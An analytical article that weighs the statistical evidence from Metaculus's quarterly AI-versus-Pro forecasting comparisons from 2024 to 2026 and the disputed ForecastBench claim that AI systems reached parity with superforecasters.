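| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the Pros' |
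|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided) | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimate) | 0.935 (two-sided) | 0.3% less |

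*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reported the Q3 2024 result, and *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* (Molly and Liptay, 2025) reported the next one. The one-sided p-value for Spring 2026 corresponds to a two-sided value of 0.49. The Summer 2026 interval is an estimate based on the score and p-value in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which imply a standard error of about 3.2 points.

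### No reliable trend up to mid-2025

The bots' score fell by 8.8 points between Q4 2024 and Q1 2025. That looks like a large step backwards, but it is within the range of chance:

1. The two confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 5.0 points for Q4 and 5.4 for Q1.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(5.0² + 5.4²), or about 7.3 points.
3. The difference is 8.8 ÷ 7.3, or 1.2 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.23.

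If the true gap had stayed the same, a change at least this large would still occur in almost one comparison out of four.

The largest difference among the first four quarters is the 11.1-point fall in score from Q4 2024 to Q2 2025 (p ≈ 0.09). Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because this pair was picked as the most extreme of six. Together, the four scores are consistent with a constant gap of about 15 points (p ≈ 0.3). Metaculus's Q2 2025 report also said the true score might have been −15 all along.

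The gap may still have changed. The standard error is about 7 points, so Metaculus would probably have missed a real change of 10 points.

### The dispute over "Bots Are Closing The Gap"

Molly and Liptay published the Q4 2024 result in February 2025 under the subtitle "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The bots' score had risen from −11.3 to −8.9, and the Pros' lead was no longer statistically significant. They reported that the improvement was not significant either.

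Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this presentation. One skimmed the summary and concluded that bots were now almost as good as Pros, then realised that a study with only one question could also have found no significant difference. Another asked Metaculus to give the size of the gap in the summary, not its statistical significance.

Metaculus conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic". Its reply also called both quarters' results null, which was wrong about Q3, when the Pros' lead was significant.

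The readers were right about the title, because the improvement of 2.4 points was only a third of its standard error. A change at least that large would occur by chance about three times in four. A single question could have produced most of it. Metaculus had asked whether Miami's lowest temperature in December 2024 would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. The bot gave this a 12% chance and the Pros gave it 86%. It happened, and the bot scored −197. At full weight, that question lowered the bot's Q4 average by about 2 points.

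### What else changed between quarters

Metaculus also altered the comparison itself during the first year, so the scores do not measure quite the same thing:

| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | Binary | Binary | Binary, multiple-choice, numeric | Binary, multiple-choice, numeric |
| Bots on the team | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Selection rule | Best-scoring team size | Best-scoring team size | Ten highest totals | Ten highest totals |
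| Weights on the Pro questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The new question types probably mattered most. On binary questions alone, the bots scored −9.8 in Q1 2025, between their scores in the two all-binary quarters of 2024. Without the multiple-choice questions, the results would have shown little sign of a setback. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 2024 questions were numeric or multiple-choice questions that Metaculus had rewritten as binary. The binary score for Q2 2025 was lower, at −14.8, but it came from only 55 questions.

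The way Metaculus chose the bot team may have made the bots look better than they were in Q4. In 2024, Metaculus ranked the bots by the lower end of their confidence intervals on the bot-only questions, then tried teams of different sizes from the top ten and kept the size that scored best. In Q4 that team was a single bot, pgodzinai, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin.

The choice of team size was close. On the bot-only questions, pgodzinai alone had a baseline score of 29.0, the top two bots together had 28.4 and the top ten had 26.3. A baseline score is a log score rescaled so that a 50% forecast gets 0 and certainty in the right answer gets 100. The difference between one bot and ten equals about 1.9 points on the head-to-head scale. If that difference had been the same on the Pro questions, a team of ten would have scored about −11 in Q4, almost exactly the Q3 result.

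Harder questions may have put the bots at a disadvantage in Q4. Metaculus deliberately asked more uncertain questions that quarter, and the ones it gave the Pros were slightly harder than the bot-only ones. On the bot-only questions, the bot team's baseline score of 62 in Q3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 77% for the actual outcome, which fell to 61% in Q4. Head-to-head scores don't fully adjust for difficulty, because on an easy question both teams are close to 100% and there is little room for a gap.

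Metaculus picked the Pro questions by hand in Q1 2025 but sampled them at random in Q2. The Pros also gained practice as a team, which Metaculus suggested as one reason the bots scored lower in Q1. If both sides were improving, the gap could have stayed the same even as the bots got better.

### Metac-gpt-4o as a yardstick

Metaculus tracked metac-gpt-4o, the baseline bot that ran on GPT-4o every quarter, to look for progress that might not show up in the gap. If other bots improve while this one stays the same, it should fall in the rankings. The Q2 2025 report added a second baseline bot using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

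| Baseline bot | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metac-gpt-4o | 4th of 55 | 17th of 44 | 44th of 45 | 82nd of 96 |
| metac-sonnet-3.5 | 13th of 55 | 42nd of 44 | 34th of 45 | 54th of 96 |

metac-gpt-4o fell from 4th place to second to last, which suggests that the other bots were improving quickly. The Sonnet bot's results are less consistent with this, since it was near the bottom by Q4 and then recovered. metac-gpt-4o also recovered a little in Q2 2025 relative to the size of the field, perhaps because Metaculus entered 42 baseline bots that quarter, some with weaker models.

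The bot metac-gpt-4o also changed somewhat. It got its news from Perplexity in Q3 2024 and from AskNews afterwards. In Q1 2025, Metaculus slightly changed the bot's prompt for binary questions and had it answer numeric and multiple-choice questions for the first time. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o during the year. The switch to AskNews and the model updates should have helped the bot, so they are unlikely to explain its fall, but the new question types could have hurt it.

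Ranks exaggerate such changes. Every bot starts with 0 points, in the middle of the leaderboard, and one that joins late or drops out early often stays near 0. A bot that answers every question slightly worse than average builds up a large negative total and ranks below those bots.

Average scores avoid this problem. Metac-gpt-4o averaged 1.3 points per question in Q4 2024 (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 6.1) and −5.5 in Q1 2025. This fall of 6.8 points is about 2.1 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03), which is moderate evidence that the average competitor improved relative to metac-gpt-4o, although the new question types may account for part of the fall. It does not show that the best bots were catching up with the Pros. Metaculus saw only weak evidence of progress on binary questions.

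### What the Pros did better in 2024

The 2024 reports covered calibration and discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. Metaculus measured discrimination as the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on questions that resolved No.

In Q3 2024, the Pros were better at both calibration and discrimination. Liptay divided each team's forecasts into five groups, from lowest to highest, and found that the bots overestimated how often events would happen. In one group, the bots' forecasts averaged 29%, but only 12% of the events occurred. Each group had only about 23 questions, so these percentages are rough. On discrimination, the Pros scored 36 percentage points and the bots 21.

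The bots also gave inconsistent forecasts on related questions. For example, Metaculus asked for the probability that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, and separately for the probabilities that it would be above $2 trillion or between the two figures. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. Across such sets of questions, their sum was 2% too high for the Pros and 24% too high for the bot team.

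Godzin's bot addressed both the bias and the inconsistency in Q4. Its prompt included the fact that only about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes, and the bot grouped related questions so the models could answer them together. Both the bot and the Pros were well calibrated that quarter.

The bot was still far behind the Pros on discrimination, scoring 26 percentage points to their 44. Molly and Liptay attributed the Pros' greater accuracy to this difference. The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. The lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot.

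Better research probably explains some of the Pros' advantage. One question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The Pros knew that it was worth about $3.6 trillion and gave a 72% chance. The bot mistakenly used $1.2 trillion and gave 3%, which gained it 124 points because Nvidia did not finish first.

### The narrowing in 2026

The next comparison after Q2 2025 came in Spring 2026, when the bot team scored −1.25, an improvement of 18.8 points. That is four times its standard error, and a change that large would happen by chance about once in 15,000 comparisons. Q2 2025 was the bots' worst quarter, so starting from it makes the improvement look larger. Measured from the average of the first four quarters, the improvement is still 13.7 points, or 4.4 standard errors.

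Changes in the design explain little of this. Metaculus used a team of ten bots, the same selection rule and a random sample of questions both times. Metaculus reports that the bots improved on every question type:

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

In Spring 2026, 9 of the 99 questions were multiple-choice, compared with 17 of 93 in Q2 2025. With the Q2 2025 mix, the Spring score would have been about −1.6 instead of −1.25, so the smaller share of multiple-choice questions made almost no difference.

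Forecast timing could have mattered more. If the bots forecast earlier in the Pros' window in 2025 than in Spring 2026, when they forecast at its end, some of the improvement may have come from fresher news.

The two teams also disagreed much less in Spring 2026, when the standard deviation of the head-to-head scores was about 18 points, down from 42 in Q2 2025 and 53 in Q1 2025. This is why the Spring confidence interval is so narrow, even though the number of questions hardly changed.

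Much of the objection to the Q4 2024 title does not apply here, because the interval is so narrow. A non-significant result still does not prove that the teams were equal. But the Q4 interval allowed for a Pro lead of almost 19 points, while the Spring interval extends only from a Pro lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2. Combining Spring and Summer 2026 gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The Pros may still be slightly better, but a gap as large as the one in Q1 2025 is no longer plausible.

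The Pros won 64% of the questions in Spring 2026. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split that uneven would occur in only about 1 in 100 tournaments. But a team can win more questions without forecasting better overall. Suppose the Pros give a 95% chance, and the bots 90%, to events that happen 92.5% of the time. The Pros gain about 5 points when an event happens and lose about 69 when it doesn't, so they win most questions but finish almost level with the bots.

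### Individual Pros against individual bots

The Pros kept a clearer lead in the individual rankings. In Q2 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In Spring 2026, Pros took the first nine places, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came 10th and 11th, ahead of the last Pro. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 points per question, just behind the ninth-placed Pro's 20.6. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had the fifth-highest average among the leading 20 but answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

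By Summer 2026, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten, according to Wilson. As in Q1 2025, these rankings are less reliable than the team result.

Teamwork probably explains why the Pros did better against the bots individually than as a team. Each Pro's forecast already drew on the group's knowledge, so the bots had more to gain when Metaculus combined the forecasts. In Spring 2026, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, about 3 points worse than the team of ten bots. But adding weak bots hurt the team. In Summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

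Results from Metaculus's open Cup also suggest that the best bots are now close to top human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Cup on August 20. These were not final standings, and de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

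### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

The leading system came from Cassi AI. A one-sided test of whether the superforecasters were more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these differences is significant, but Cassi's result is the closest to parity.

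ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and suit systems that can quickly look up past data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often require judgment about unusual events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

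The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would compare with AI systems on later questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the parity claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objected that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their views. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really dataset questions.

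Another concern was that the systems might be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given in ForecastBench. Good Judgment said the institute had not established whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or mostly repeating the market. This would matter less to someone who only wants an accurate probability, but a system that follows the market cannot correct the market's mistakes.

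Good Judgment pointed to Metaculus as a better source of evidence because its human forecasts were recent and its Pros had led every quarterly comparison "by a large margin". That was true of the results Metaculus had published by July. The Spring 2026 result, published in September, avoids the problems of an old human baseline and forecasters working alone. But Metaculus's tournaments still use only short-term questions, so, as Good Judgment cautioned, they provide little evidence about forecasts years ahead.
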